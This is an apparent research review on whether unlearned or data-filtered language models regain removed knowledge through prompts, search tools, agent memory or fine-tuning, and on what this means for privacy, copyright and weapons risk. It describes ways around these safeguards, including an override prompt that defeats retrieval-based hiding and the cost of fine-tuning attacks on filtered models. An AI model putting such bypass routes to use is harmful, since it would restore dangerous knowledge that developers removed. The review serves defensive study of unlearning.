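A user who pastes a large, unsorted collection into a long prompt will usually include errors and outdated claims along with the facts. If the model has really lost the subject, adding more documents can therefore lower its accuracy.

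Each noisy passage in these prompts was only one paragraph long, and the tests used a model with about two billion parameters. Peng and colleagues leave long-context retrieval, multi-document prompts and models above eight billion parameters to later work, so nobody has yet shown how a large unlearned model responds when its prompt contains a whole book about the subject it unlearned.

### Can a model learn a new subject from its prompt?

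Tests on ordinary models offer indirect evidence. If a strong model can use a long prompt to learn a subject it has never encountered, a strong model trained on filtered data could probably learn the missing subject that way too. Many older tests of long prompts only check whether a model can find and understand a passage. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test whether a model can learn something new from the prompt and then use it.

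Their benchmark has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, all written by experts. Some contexts are invented, such as the laws and past court cases of a fictional country. Others alter real material, for instance by changing a scientific definition, and a third group draws on recent or obscure specialist texts. To check that the knowledge was new, the researchers tested the tasks without the context, and the solving rate was below 1%. Inputs average 10,400 tokens and the longest has 65,000, so nearly all would fit into a million-token window many times over.

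The researchers tested ten models with their reasoning modes on. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%.

| Type of context | Average input (tokens) | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | 8,300 | 25.3 | 17.9 |
| System of rules | 12,200 | 23.7 | 17.3 |
| Procedures | 8,500 | 23.8 | 18.5 |
| Data and simulations | 16,700 | 18.1 | 11.7 |

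All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced most of them, so current systems may score higher. However, GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%, less than its predecessor, partly because it more often broke explicit constraints in the context.

Solving rates fell as inputs grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was more than 20 percentage points lower in the longest group than in the shortest. The exact lengths are uncertain, because the longest group supposedly starts at 120,000 tokens, nearly twice the stated maximum input. Length may not be the only cause of the decline. Tasks based on data and simulations have the longest inputs on average, but they are also hard because the model has to discover a pattern that the context never states.

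More reasoning helped a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 23.7% at high effort.

A model can find a fact in its context and still fail to apply it. In one task, the context was the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. A user asked for an urgent delivery of dangerous goods in strong wind and told the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that wasn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly rejected the command. But its safe alternative left out the required request for airspace and didn't specify which drone to send or where, though both details were in the prompt. The model failed the task because it met only two of the four requirements.

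### What models miss when everything is in the prompt

A score of 23.7% makes the models look worse at reading than they are, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on an expert's checklist. The lists average 16.6 requirements. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 at medium effort met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. If the misses had fallen at random, it would have solved even fewer:

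$$0.76^{16.6}\approx 0.01.$$

So the misses tend to cluster, with some answers completely right and others wrong in several places.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the requirements mainly into content, meaning the facts the answer must state, and local rules, such as the format of a report, the order of its steps or what to do in an exceptional case. In one example, a model has to look for anomalies in a stream of events, and the 40,000-token context gives the exact warning to use for any missing event number. A model that finds the gap but words the warning differently still fails.

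Local rules made up 55% of all requirements and content made up 23%. The classifiers' labels differed for the rest. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single requirement, and in three quarters of them that requirement was a local rule. Zhong and colleagues conclude that picking up such rules is a key bottleneck. Of the local rules, 77% appear only in the surrounding context, not in the question.

A simpler possible explanation is that local rules account for most of the failures mainly because they make up most of the checklists. The pass rates for these rules, weighted by the number of requirements of each type, average about 77%, almost the same as the 76% for all requirements. The model therefore seems to have missed facts about as often as rules. A user trying to restore removed knowledge cannot assume that the model will get the facts right and make mistakes only in formatting.

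Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods with GPT-5.1, including several that search the context for relevant passages or reorganise it, and others that make the model check its own work. None improved on giving the model the whole context by more than one percentage point.

Their own method did somewhat better. The model lists the rules its answer must follow, writes a draft, checks it against the list and repairs any violations. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1% to 19.4%. Lists taken from other tasks lowered scores below the starting point, so the gain came from having the right rules and not just from extra computation. An attacker could use the same procedure, since it needs no access to the weights, but most of the tasks would remain unsolved.

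### Which removed knowledge is easy to restore?

A single fact is the easiest knowledge to restore. A user can supply the birthplace of Tomas Verhelling, the invented author from Ghent, in one sentence, so a longer context window doesn't help. A method such as RMU can stop this by preventing the model from processing the sentence properly.

A removed book is also fairly easy to restore if the user has a copy, because the window can hold it and many questions depend on one passage. A question about how a character changes over thirty chapters is harder, because the model has to gather and weigh evidence from distant parts of the book. A larger window helps with such questions because the user no longer has to guess which chapters matter.

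Personal details are less predictable. A full profile is short, but someone without one might paste in years of messages and ask the model to work out where a person lives or whom they married. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page describes a companion benchmark with 405 tasks based on material such as everyday conversations, fragmented notes and records of people's behaviour. It does not test unlearned models, but its tasks are close to what such a user would attempt. A long window would fit more of the messages, though the false-statement results suggest that a model with no memory of the person could easily choose the wrong detail when the messages conflict.

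Models have intermediate success with written rules. In Dou and colleagues' tests, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved looking up and applying legal or technical regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. The models did much worse, by more than 25 points in one case, when they had to act as a legal adviser and decide which facts and principles mattered in a messy case. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks based on a new mathematical system. Models therefore do better with a prompt that states exactly what to do in each case than with one that gives a body of theory they have to extend.

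Knowledge is even harder to restore when the user can supply only raw evidence for it. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data but only 16.8% of those based on observations, where most models scored below 12%. If a developer has removed a scientific law, pasting in the measurements behind it will usually help the model less than pasting in a textbook page that states it.

Restoring knowledge of a whole practical field combines most of these difficulties. The user has to choose a small part of the literature, and the model has to assemble steps from several documents without leaving any out. GPT-5.1 met only 66% of the requirements about completeness and 68% of those about order, compared with 81% of those about checks and exceptional cases. A missing step can ruin the result of a laboratory procedure. Beginners would need the model most, but they might not notice the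 gap and ask again, as a knowledgeable user could.

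## What changes when the model can search for the material?

A model with a search tool can bring removed knowledge into its own prompt, so the user no longer has to have the text or know that it exists. In the most direct tests so far, unlearned models with search tools regained much of what they had lost about famous people and the Harry Potter books. But these subjects are among the easiest to look up. In another experiment, a search tool made unlearned models worse, even on facts they were meant to keep. Search can also bring back removed knowledge when nobody is trying to recover it, because the same fact often remains in a company's files, on the web or in an assistant's saved notes.

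### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks a model that has unlearned Tomas Verhelling, the invented author from Ghent, where he was born. The model first has to decide to search, and it may not do so if it doesn't recognize that it lacks the answer. After NPO, for example, it may fluently name the wrong city instead of searching. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B a search tool. After NPO, the model used the tool for only 41.5% of the questions about removed authors, compared with 96% after each of two other methods.

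Next, the model writes a query. This is easy when the question contains Verhelling's name, but harder when the user asks about "the piano tuner's son who wrote sea mysteries" and the model no longer connects the description with the name. Searching for papers in a whole research field is harder still, because the useful ones contain technical terms that a model that has lost the field may never put in a query. Even good retrieval software depends on the wording of the query. *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that two standard retrievers picked the right entry for about 98% of questions, and that the misses came from questions that didn't name the topic.

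The retriever then ranks the available texts. Some retrievers count the words a text shares with the query and give rare words more weight. Others turn the query and each text into lists of numbers, $q$ and $d$, and measure how closely the two point in the same direction:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}.$$

Both methods measure similarity, not truth. An expert can often spot an unreliable source or a page about the wrong person, but a model without knowledge of the subject is less able to do so. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, an unlearned model with a search tool answered a question about the invented author Raven Marais by describing the childhood of another invented author, Simon Makoni.

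Software places the top-ranked passages in the prompt, but a model treated with RMU may be unable to use them. A model that can use them still has to choose between conflicting passages, and a model with no memory of Verhelling has less knowledge to help it choose.

An agent is a system in which the model can repeat this process, reading each result and choosing what to do next. Repetition helps a model that doesn't know a subject, because the first page may contain the terms it needs for the second query. It also creates more chances to fail. If a task needs four facts from four pages, and the agent finds and reads each one correctly 80% of the time, it gets all four in only

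$$0.8^4\approx 41\%$$

of attempts. With one independent retry after each failure, the rate for a single fact would rise to 96% and the rate for all four to about 85%. But the agent will only retry if it notices that something went wrong, and that is often what takes knowledge of the subject.

### Pasted text, a fixed store and the open web

When a user pastes in a known document, the model only has to read it. This is the easiest case for the model, but it demands the most from the user, who has to do the searching and ranking beforehand.

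With a fixed document store, such as a company's contracts or a hospital's guidelines, the software does some of that work. The collection is small compared with the web and somebody chose its contents, so a simple query will often find the right text. If the store doesn't contain the fact, no query will help. The operator can also delete a document from the store, which nobody can do for the whole web.

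An agent on the open web can reach almost anything public and needs the least help from its user. But it has to select the right material itself, from results that may include outdated pages, errors and people who share a name. For one fact about a well-known person, searching may work almost as well as pasting in the answer. For a practical field, though, the agent has to choose a few useful documents out of thousands.

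### Unlearned models with search tools

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, tested what happens when a developer releases an unlearned model and somebody else attaches tools to it. They made small Qwen models unlearn facts about 100 famous people or the Harry Potter books, then asked the models about the removed material with and without tools. They scored responses to the questions about people by the share of the right answer's words that appeared in the response in the same order.

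| Material | Model | Original, no tools | Original, tools | NPO, no tools | NPO, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people | Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| Famous people | Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 | 67.6 | 35.1 | 61.7 |
| Famous people | Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 86.7 | 28.3 | 86.0 |
| Harry Potter | Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| Harry Potter | Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 |

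On Qwen-3-8B, unlearning lowered the score by about 30 points without tools and by less than one point with them. On Qwen-3-4B, tools roughly halved the effect of NPO and of a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know, but gradient ascent and DPO lowered the score slightly more with tools than without. All four unlearned models still scored higher with tools than the original model did without them. The tools helped the original models too, so these gains mostly come from information the tools supplied and are weak evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. Some of the increase may come from longer answers, because extra words don't lower the score for questions about people.

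The tools included live web and Wikipedia search, as well as two local databases, one of summaries about famous people and one of passages from the Harry Potter books. The main scores combine all of these, so they don't show how the models would have done with the web alone. When Chen and colleagues replaced several search tools with similar ones, Qwen-3-4B after NPO still scored 64.0.

The questions were also easy to answer by searching, because a question about a celebrity usually contains the best search term and thousands of pages repeat the answer. Even so, Qwen-3-4B after NPO used a tool on only 76.6% of the questions about removed people. A subject whose key terms the user doesn't know would be a much harder test of the earlier steps.

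Lin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They made models unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors, then gave the models a tool for searching a local collection of 800 web pages about the benchmark's authors. The scores below measure word overlap between the model's answer and the right one. "KL" is gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The last two columns give the percentage of questions about removed authors for which the model searched and the percentage for which it returned nothing.

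| Model and method | Removed authors, no search | Removed authors, search | Other authors, no search | Other authors, search | Searched | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 | 16.4 | 48.7 | 24.8 | 96.0 | 0 |
| Llama, KL | 47.9 | 16.9 | 50.4 | 24.8 | 96.0 | 0 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 | 14.5 | 34.4 | 15.2 | 41.5 | 0 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 | 4.1 | 32.0 | 5.3 | 78.0 | 58.0 |
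| Qwen, KL | 16.8 | 14.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 60.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 | 10.7 | 24.7 | 15.1 | 73.5 | 29.0 |

These models were bad at using the search tool. It lowered their scores for the authors they were supposed to remember, so their low scores for removed authors are not a sign of better forgetting. Lin and colleagues suggest that the altered weights of the Llama models conflicted with the retrieved text. But they didn't give the original models the tool, so the cause could equally be the extra training on TOFU or the way the tool worked.

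It is also unclear whether the collection contained the answers. The paper describes records for all 200 authors, but elsewhere it states that neither the web pages nor the saved memory had any record of the removed authors. If those records were missing, the experiment could not have shown recovery through search.

Chen and colleagues' results are therefore the better evidence that search can undo unlearning. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that a small unlearned model can't always use a search tool it is given.

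### What a supplied abstract implies about search

No one seems to have published a test in which a model trained on filtered data could use a live search tool. The closest evidence is the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues, in which filtered models used a supplied abstract almost as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers take this as a sign that search tools could weaken filtering, but they selected the right abstract and put it in the prompt themselves.

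The result implies that if a search returns a short passage stating the answer, a filtered model can probably use it. Filtering therefore offers little protection for a fact that one obvious query would find.

The test does not show that a filtered agent could find the passage. An agent draws partly on its weights for the terms that make a good query, so filtering might harm searching more than reading. The test also does not show whether the agent would reject a bad source or notice a missing step in a set of instructions.

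A direct test would give filtered and unfiltered assistants the same search tool and the same questions, worded without the key terms. Researchers would need to record whether the model searched, whether the right page appeared and whether the model used it. Lin and colleagues point out about their own experiment that an overall score does not show which of these steps failed.

### Knowledge that returns without an attacker

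Suppose Verhelling asks a publisher to remove his personal details from its assistant, and the developer uses unlearning to remove them from the model. His old contract, which lists his birthplace, is still in the publisher's files. Months later, an employee who isn't trying to get around the removal asks the assistant to draft a short biography of him. The assistant searches the files, finds the contract and includes his birthplace.

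Web search can also bring back suppressed material. Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer suppresses the text of copyrighted books before releasing a model, and another company adds web search to make its writing assistant more accurate. The assistant can then find and repeat passages from the books.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer promised. If the developer promised only to stop using somebody's data in the weights, an assistant can find and cite a public page without breaking that promise. But it would break a promise that the system would not reveal the information, even if it cited a source. Chen and colleagues likewise do not treat every cited answer as a failure of unlearning.

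Many agents also save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. These notes are harder to clean than a set of files because the agent keeps rewriting them. An address that a user mentions may end up in a summary of the conversation, a profile of the user and the index that the retriever searches. Deleting the original message leaves the other copies in place.

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports that deleting the stored record from an agent partway through a task changed nothing, because the information survived in the agent's answers, summaries, plans and cached computations. On one set of tasks, 98% of the leaks passed through values that steer the agent's actions. For example, an agent told to forget an old address might still send a parcel there. One method removed the leaks by tracing where each piece of the agent's state came from. It had to recompute 133 tokens,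 compared with 1,235 for a full reset.

Users can also ask an agent in ordinary language to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) introduces BEMULA, a benchmark for such requests, and reports that the deleted information often remained retrievable. The benchmark must also check that the rest of the memory still works, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by wiping everything or refusing all related questions.

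In Lin and colleagues' experiment, saved memory raised scores, but search did not. For Qwen after KL unlearning, the score on removed authors rose from 16.8 to 30.1. Across all six unlearned models, the average score on the other authors rose from 34.9 to 56.8. In one answer about Raven Marais, a removed author, the model with memory correctly mentioned that Marais's mother was a zoologist, while the model without memory left her out. This suggests that the memory contained the removed facts, but the paper's descriptions conflict, so this is uncertain.

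Knowledge can also move from the weights to the memory. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) calls this "information backflow". An operator deletes a fact from the memory, but the model still has it in its weights, mentions it in a later conversation and saves it again. The paper proposes removing the fact from both places together. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers tested this on medical questions, with an 8-billion-parameter model and a memory of 2,000 entries. The survey concludes that the test shows coordinating the two deletions helped in a controlled prototype, but does not show that it removed the information completely or would still work if an old copy of the memory came back into use.

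### Hiding knowledge through the store

Wang and colleagues used retrieval as a method of unlearning in 2024. Their method does not change the model's weights. It adds an entry to the document store for each topic the model should no longer discuss. Each entry contains a description of the topic, so that the retriever will find it, and an instruction to keep the topic confidential. When a user asks about one of these topics, such as Harry Potter, the retriever adds the matching entry to the prompt and the model declines to answer.

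The test covered 100 Wikipedia topics with five questions each, and GPT-4o judged whether the model appeared to have forgotten them. The method succeeded on 99.2% of the questions with GPT-4o as the model, 99.5% with Gemini and 99.8% with Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with 35.9% for gradient ascent on the Llama model. Setting up five topics took about a minute, while gradient ascent took 79 minutes. Both parts of the entry were necessary. With the description alone, the retriever found the entry 98.6% of the time, but the model withheld the answer in only 5.2% of cases.

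A missed search ordinarily leaves the model without the fact, but in this design the fact is still in the weights and nothing stops the model from stating it. The method can also fail against a user who knows how it works. When prompts told Llama to ignore the instruction, the method's success rate fell to 83.5% if the attacker had seen none of the entry and to 20.2% if the attacker had seen all of it.

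To hide a particular training example, such as a personal record, Wang and colleagues store the example itself with an instruction to keep it secret. In their illustration, the entry contains an invented woman's address and email. The operator therefore makes another copy of the private information and puts it in the prompt whenever somebody asks about her. This may hide the record from ordinary users, but it doesn't delete any of the information.

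### Keeping the facts outside the weights

A limited-memory language model is designed so that facts can be deleted from an external database. Its training discourages it from memorising facts and teaches it to look them up in the database instead. The database consists of triples, such as "Geri Halliwell – Famous For – Spice Girls". An operator can make the model forget a fact by deleting its triple, without retraining. In the 2025 paper that introduced the design, tests of such deletions on TOFU showed no significant difference from a model that had never seen the data.

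*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) checked whether deleted facts survived anywhere else. Raeesi and Roed asked the released 382-million-parameter model each question under three conditions: with the full database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookup switched off. Before deleting each fact, they removed every version of its triple that used another name for the same person, place or relation.

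Let $o$ be the right answer to a question about fact $f$, $Y_{\text{on}}(f)$ the model's answer after deletion with lookup on, and $Y_{\text{off}}(f)$ its answer with lookup off. Leakage from the weights is

$$L(f)=\mathbb{I}[Y_{\text{off}}(f)=o],$$

and recovery through the database is

$$R(f)=\mathbb{I}[Y_{\text{on}}(f)=o\ \text{ and }\ Y_{\text{off}}(f)\neq o].$$

$\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Over 12,228 tests, leakage averaged 0.11%, or about 13 correct answers. Almost everything that survived came through the database. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers with lookup on. Raeesi and Roed built the first four databases, all small, to make deletion easier or harder.

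| Database | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | about 33 | 3.7 |
| Facts under other names | about 33 | 6.2 |
| Similar facts with different answers | about 46 | 7.2 |
| Other facts with the same answer | about 33 | 13.6 |
| Released database | about 46 | 0.7 |

In the hardest case, about two fifths of the original accuracy remained. For example, the researchers deleted the triple naming Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but the retriever returned a near-equivalent triple naming the same city as the seat of the country's government. A software setting probably made this worse, because it let the retriever return the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query.

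The low leakage is good evidence that this model doesn't readily output deleted facts, but weaker evidence that its weights contain no trace of them. The model learned to rely on lookups, so it may fail to answer without one even if its weights retain some of the deleted information. Raeesi and Roed reworded the questions in six ordinary ways, a much milder test than the optimised text that restored knowledge in other models. The model is also very small by current standards and often wrong even with its database intact, so a larger one might memorise more.

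If the result holds for larger models, the hard part of unlearning becomes finding every database entry that states or nearly states the fact. A database is easier to inspect than a set of weights. But deleting those entries doesn't remove the fact from a page that the user pastes in or an agent finds on the web, and a model trained to depend on outside facts might be especially likely to use such a page.

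## When does ununlearning matter, and who gains from it?

Ununlearning matters most when a developer has removed knowledge to stop people from acting on it. It usually matters less when the developer wanted to protect someone's privacy or copyright, because a user who pastes in the private record or the protected book already has it. Even with dangerous knowledge, an attacker gains from supplying the text only if the model adds something to it and the attacker can't get the same help more easily elsewhere.

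### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims that are now both called "unlearning". Removal, the aim of exact unlearning, takes the influence of particular training data out of the model. Suppression makes the model less likely to produce certain content, or uses a filter to block that content before the user sees it. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU are approximate methods, so they all count as suppression.

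Preventing a model from outputting information and removing that information from its weights are separate aims, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. For example, a model trained not to output someone's phone number may still hold the number in its weights, and a model that never saw the number may still produce it because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like.

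As with search, what counts as a failure depends on what the developer promised. Text a user pastes in can break a promise about outputs, but not one about training data. Bogen and colleagues suspect that many people who ask for unlearning mainly care about outputs, so even perfect removal might not give them what they want.

### Privacy

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, with some exceptions. Suppose that Tomas Verhelling, the invented author from Ghent, makes such a request and the developer retrains the model without his details. His publisher then pastes his contract into the prompt and asks when the next manuscript is due. The model's answer contains only information that the publisher could already read in the contract. If the publisher had no right to keep the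 contract, then keeping and using it was wrong, and changing the model's weights would not fix that.

The case is different if a stranger mentions only the sea mysteries and the model replies with Verhelling's home address. This failure is called reactivation, and it is the one to test for when handling a privacy request.

A model can also reveal private information by inferring it. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of many similar people. A user supplies the person's address and some demographic facts, and the model infers the person's health status. Bogen and colleagues relate this case to ununlearning, although the user never supplies the sensitive fact. Exact unlearning cannot prevent the inference, because it does not depend on the removed records. Even a wrong inference about someone's health can do harm.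 California's privacy regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone.

The law's requirements for the model itself are less clear. In the law review article *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) argue that suppression does not amount to erasure under Article 17, because the data and their influence remain in the model. They think that, on a literal reading of the right, only exact unlearning or a method with a comparable mathematical guarantee gives a regulator good reason to believe the data are gone.

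Bogen and colleagues are less certain, because lawyers still dispute how Article 17 applies to trained models. They cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results within the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. By analogy, a regulator might accept suppression if the developer had made a reasonable effort. The analogy is imperfect, since a search engine mostly links to other people's pages, while a developer has used the data to build its own product.

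Hutson and colleagues also discuss prompts that reintroduce unlearned information, and ask whether personal data count as erased if a model can regenerate them. The answer depends on whether the prompt stated the data or only hinted at them. A regulator who treated both cases as proof of failed erasure would be asking developers to build models that cannot process a letter if it contains the address of someone who has requested deletion.

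For some complaints, the model's output hardly matters. A person may object only that a company trained on their data without consent. Bogen and colleagues suggest that removal alone might then be enough, even if the model can still infer things about the person from data the company was entitled to use.

### Copyright

Copyright protects how a work expresses something, but not its facts or ideas. If a reader pastes in a chapter of a detective novel and asks who had the key to the library, the answer is a fact about the plot, and the model can give it without reproducing any of the author's prose. Critics and teachers often ask such questions. Making the model unable to read the chapter would block these uses and benefit the author little.

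The author has a stronger complaint if the model writes out pages of the novel after a user types only its first sentence. This is reactivation again, and it gives the user a copy they may not have bought. A user who pastes in the chapter and has the model copy it back gains only a second copy. Whether that infringes depends partly on what the user does next. Bogen and colleagues think courts are unlikely to hold someone liable for generating an image of Mickey Mouse and keeping it private.

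Courts in the United States compare two works by asking whether they are "substantially similar", a judgement no one has reduced to a formula. Parody and criticism may count as fair use even when they borrow heavily. The same output may be lawful in a parody and unlawful in a pirated edition, so an unlearning method cannot take these differences into account.

Removing every copy of a work may not prevent similar outputs either. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. It can still generate something very like Mickey Mouse from a prompt that gives only the name. Bogen and colleagues attribute this to personal photographs in the training data, such as pictures that visitors took at Disney World. This is more a gap in the filtering than a case of ununlearning, because the user supplied no picture and the training data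 still contained the character.

Ununlearning could still confuse a copyright dispute. Suppose an author shows a court that a model produced a passage close to one in her novel. If her prompt quoted the surrounding paragraphs, the resemblance may come as much from the prompt as from the weights. Giving the same prompt to a model trained without the novel would help show how much each contributed, but Bogen and colleagues warn that such a comparison is hard to trust. Other copies of the novel, or works based on it, may remain in the training data, and two training runs on identical data can produce quite different models.

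### Dangerous capabilities

A developer who removes knowledge about weapons from a model wants to prevent attacks. The harm to victims is the same whether the model learned a crucial step in training or read it in the prompt. If the model gives real help with an attack, the removal has failed, even if no knowledge of the subject remains in the weights.

Bogen and colleagues observe that tests of unlearning often miss this kind of failure. Many of them use WMDP, whose multiple-choice format doesn't let a user supply material and ask the model to reason about it. The open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues partly fills this gap, but it measures only whether a model can find an answer in an abstract.

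Someone who gets a chemical formula from a model still has to obtain the ingredients, do the work and recognise mistakes before they can cause harm. AI companies' safety frameworks therefore often define risk in terms of the user as well as the model. In an early version of OpenAI's framework, for instance, the test was whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with only basic training in the field. By that standard, the relevant measure is how much more a person can do with the model than without it, which researchers call uplift. A high open-book score does not by itself show that a model is dangerous.

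### Does someone who has the material need the model?

A person who can supply the dangerous material may gain very little by giving it to a model. O'Brien and colleagues say that a model probably offers limited uplift to an attacker who could connect it to a search tool, because the attacker could use the tool directly. This reasoning applies even more strongly to pasted text, which the user has already found.

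The objection is convincing when the user wants a fact that the text states. In the open-book biology test, for example, the user could have read the abstract instead.

Many people have texts they can't use. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who has found a recipe for a toxic molecule but doesn't understand its finer points. A model could explain them, or supply a harmless-looking detail about a reaction when that detail is all the user lacks. They anticipate the objection that a search engine might have given the same help, and they leave open whether current models lower the barrier enough to matter.

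A model could also translate a paper from a language the user cannot read, combine scattered documents into one plan, or work out why an attempt failed. Some kinds of help depend far more than others on the knowledge the developer removed. Translation mainly requires knowing the two languages, which a filtered model still does. Explaining a difficult passage requires some background, though ordinary chemistry or biology may be enough. Troubleshooting often requires experience that the documents leave out, so a model that has lost knowledge of the field may be able to give only general advice.

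So the objection is too strong, but removal still limits what the user can get, because the model can add to the supplied text only what it has kept or can infer. Removal should therefore hinder an attacker least when the documents are complete but hard to read, and most when they leave out the practical knowledge that experts take for granted.

People with some training may gain the most from ununlearning. An expert needs little explanation, and a complete beginner may miss the model's mistakes. Someone with a year or two of laboratory experience could choose sensible documents to give the model, ask about unclear parts and catch the worst mistakes. This is a guess, because researchers have mostly tested unlearned models by asking them questions, and hardly ever with people trying to complete a task.

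### How to measure the gain

A suitable experiment would give people a practical task and a fixed set of documents, and compare how they do with and without the unlearned model. People do a task better the second time, so the researchers would have to assign them to the two conditions at random, or give each person two similar tasks in random order. A third condition, with the same documents and the original model, would show how much protection the removal still gives.

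Let $s_D$ be the success rate with the documents alone, $s_U$ the rate with the documents and the unlearned model, and $s_O$ the rate with the documents and the original model. Then

$$\text{gain from ununlearning}=s_U-s_D,\qquad \text{help that removal prevented}=s_O-s_U.$$

Suppose 20% of people succeed with the documents alone, 35% with the unlearned model and 50% with the original. Ununlearning then raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, and removal still keeps it 15 points below the original model's. If $s_U$ were no higher than $s_D$, the objection that the attacker doesn't need the model would be right for that task and those people. Researchers could filter a harmless subject, such as repairing an unfamiliar instrument, out of a model's training data and run the experiment on that.

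No published trial seems to have done this. The closest is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

These percentages fit four successes among 77 people and five among 76, a difference of one person. The trial provides no evidence that the models helped novices finish the sequence, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

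The trial bears only indirectly on ununlearning, because it used models from mid-2025 that had not been through unlearning. It also didn't give both groups the same documents. It compared using a model with searching the internet, so it provides little evidence about how much a model helps someone who already has the right text. If models with all their knowledge barely help novices, unlearned models given some pasted papers would probably help them even less, which supports the objection. But that inference holds only for models about as capable as those in the trial, and much more capable ones have since appeared.

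### Other ways to get the same help

An attacker will not bother to restore knowledge to one model if another model of similar ability never lost it. This limits what any single developer can achieve by removing knowledge from its own model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Once a downloadable model has both the knowledge and enough skill to use it, an attacker gains little from ununlearning.

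Ununlearning makes more sense when the unlearned model is much more capable than any model that still has the knowledge. An attacker can then use a weaker model that has the knowledge, a stronger one that needs it supplied in context, or both, with the weaker model writing background text for the stronger one. How well the combination works would depend on the weaker model's accuracy, and the stronger one might not detect its errors.

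Fine-tuning is the other alternative for anyone who can train the model, and it easily defeats most unlearning methods. Earlier studies reviewed by O'Brien and colleagues found that several hundred training steps or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards. In their own tests, circuit breaking on an otherwise unfiltered model quickly stopped working after training on ordinary encyclopaedia text. An attacker who has such a model doesn't need to find any hazardous papers, whereas ununlearning by supply would require the right one.

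Filtered models were much harder to retrain. They substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. Each attack took around 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per processor.

The training therefore takes little computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect finding good training text to be harder. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for the real subject.

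Ununlearning also depends on finding good text, but one abstract in the prompt may be enough to answer a narrow question, which makes it an easier attack on a filtered model than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could in principle teach the model the whole field, so the user would no longer have to choose the right document for each question.

The table's figure of 300 million tokens for undoing a filter applies only to the largest model in one experiment. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about one billion parameters after filtering out the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. They then fine-tuned the models on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until the models predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did.

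| Protection | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The last method regularly interrupts ordinary training with a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. With this method, the attack took about twenty times as long as with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and 0.10 million would easily fit in a one-million-token context window.

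O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a larger model could answer questions about biology, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well small models predicted the next token of a medical article. A model can improve at that prediction by picking up the style and vocabulary of research papers. The unfiltered model that set Glarou and Jaggi's target had no extra training on PubMed, so the filtered ones could catch up partly by getting used to the format. Their result shows that resistance to fine-tuning depends heavily on the subject, the model and the test, but it does not show that 100,000 tokens can teach a model medicine.

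### Users of a service and holders of the weights

Most users of a hosted model can't change its weights. If the service offers no fine-tuning, they can restore removed knowledge only through the model's input, so ununlearning matters more to them than to anyone who can retrain the model. The provider can still inspect inputs and outputs, and can close an account.

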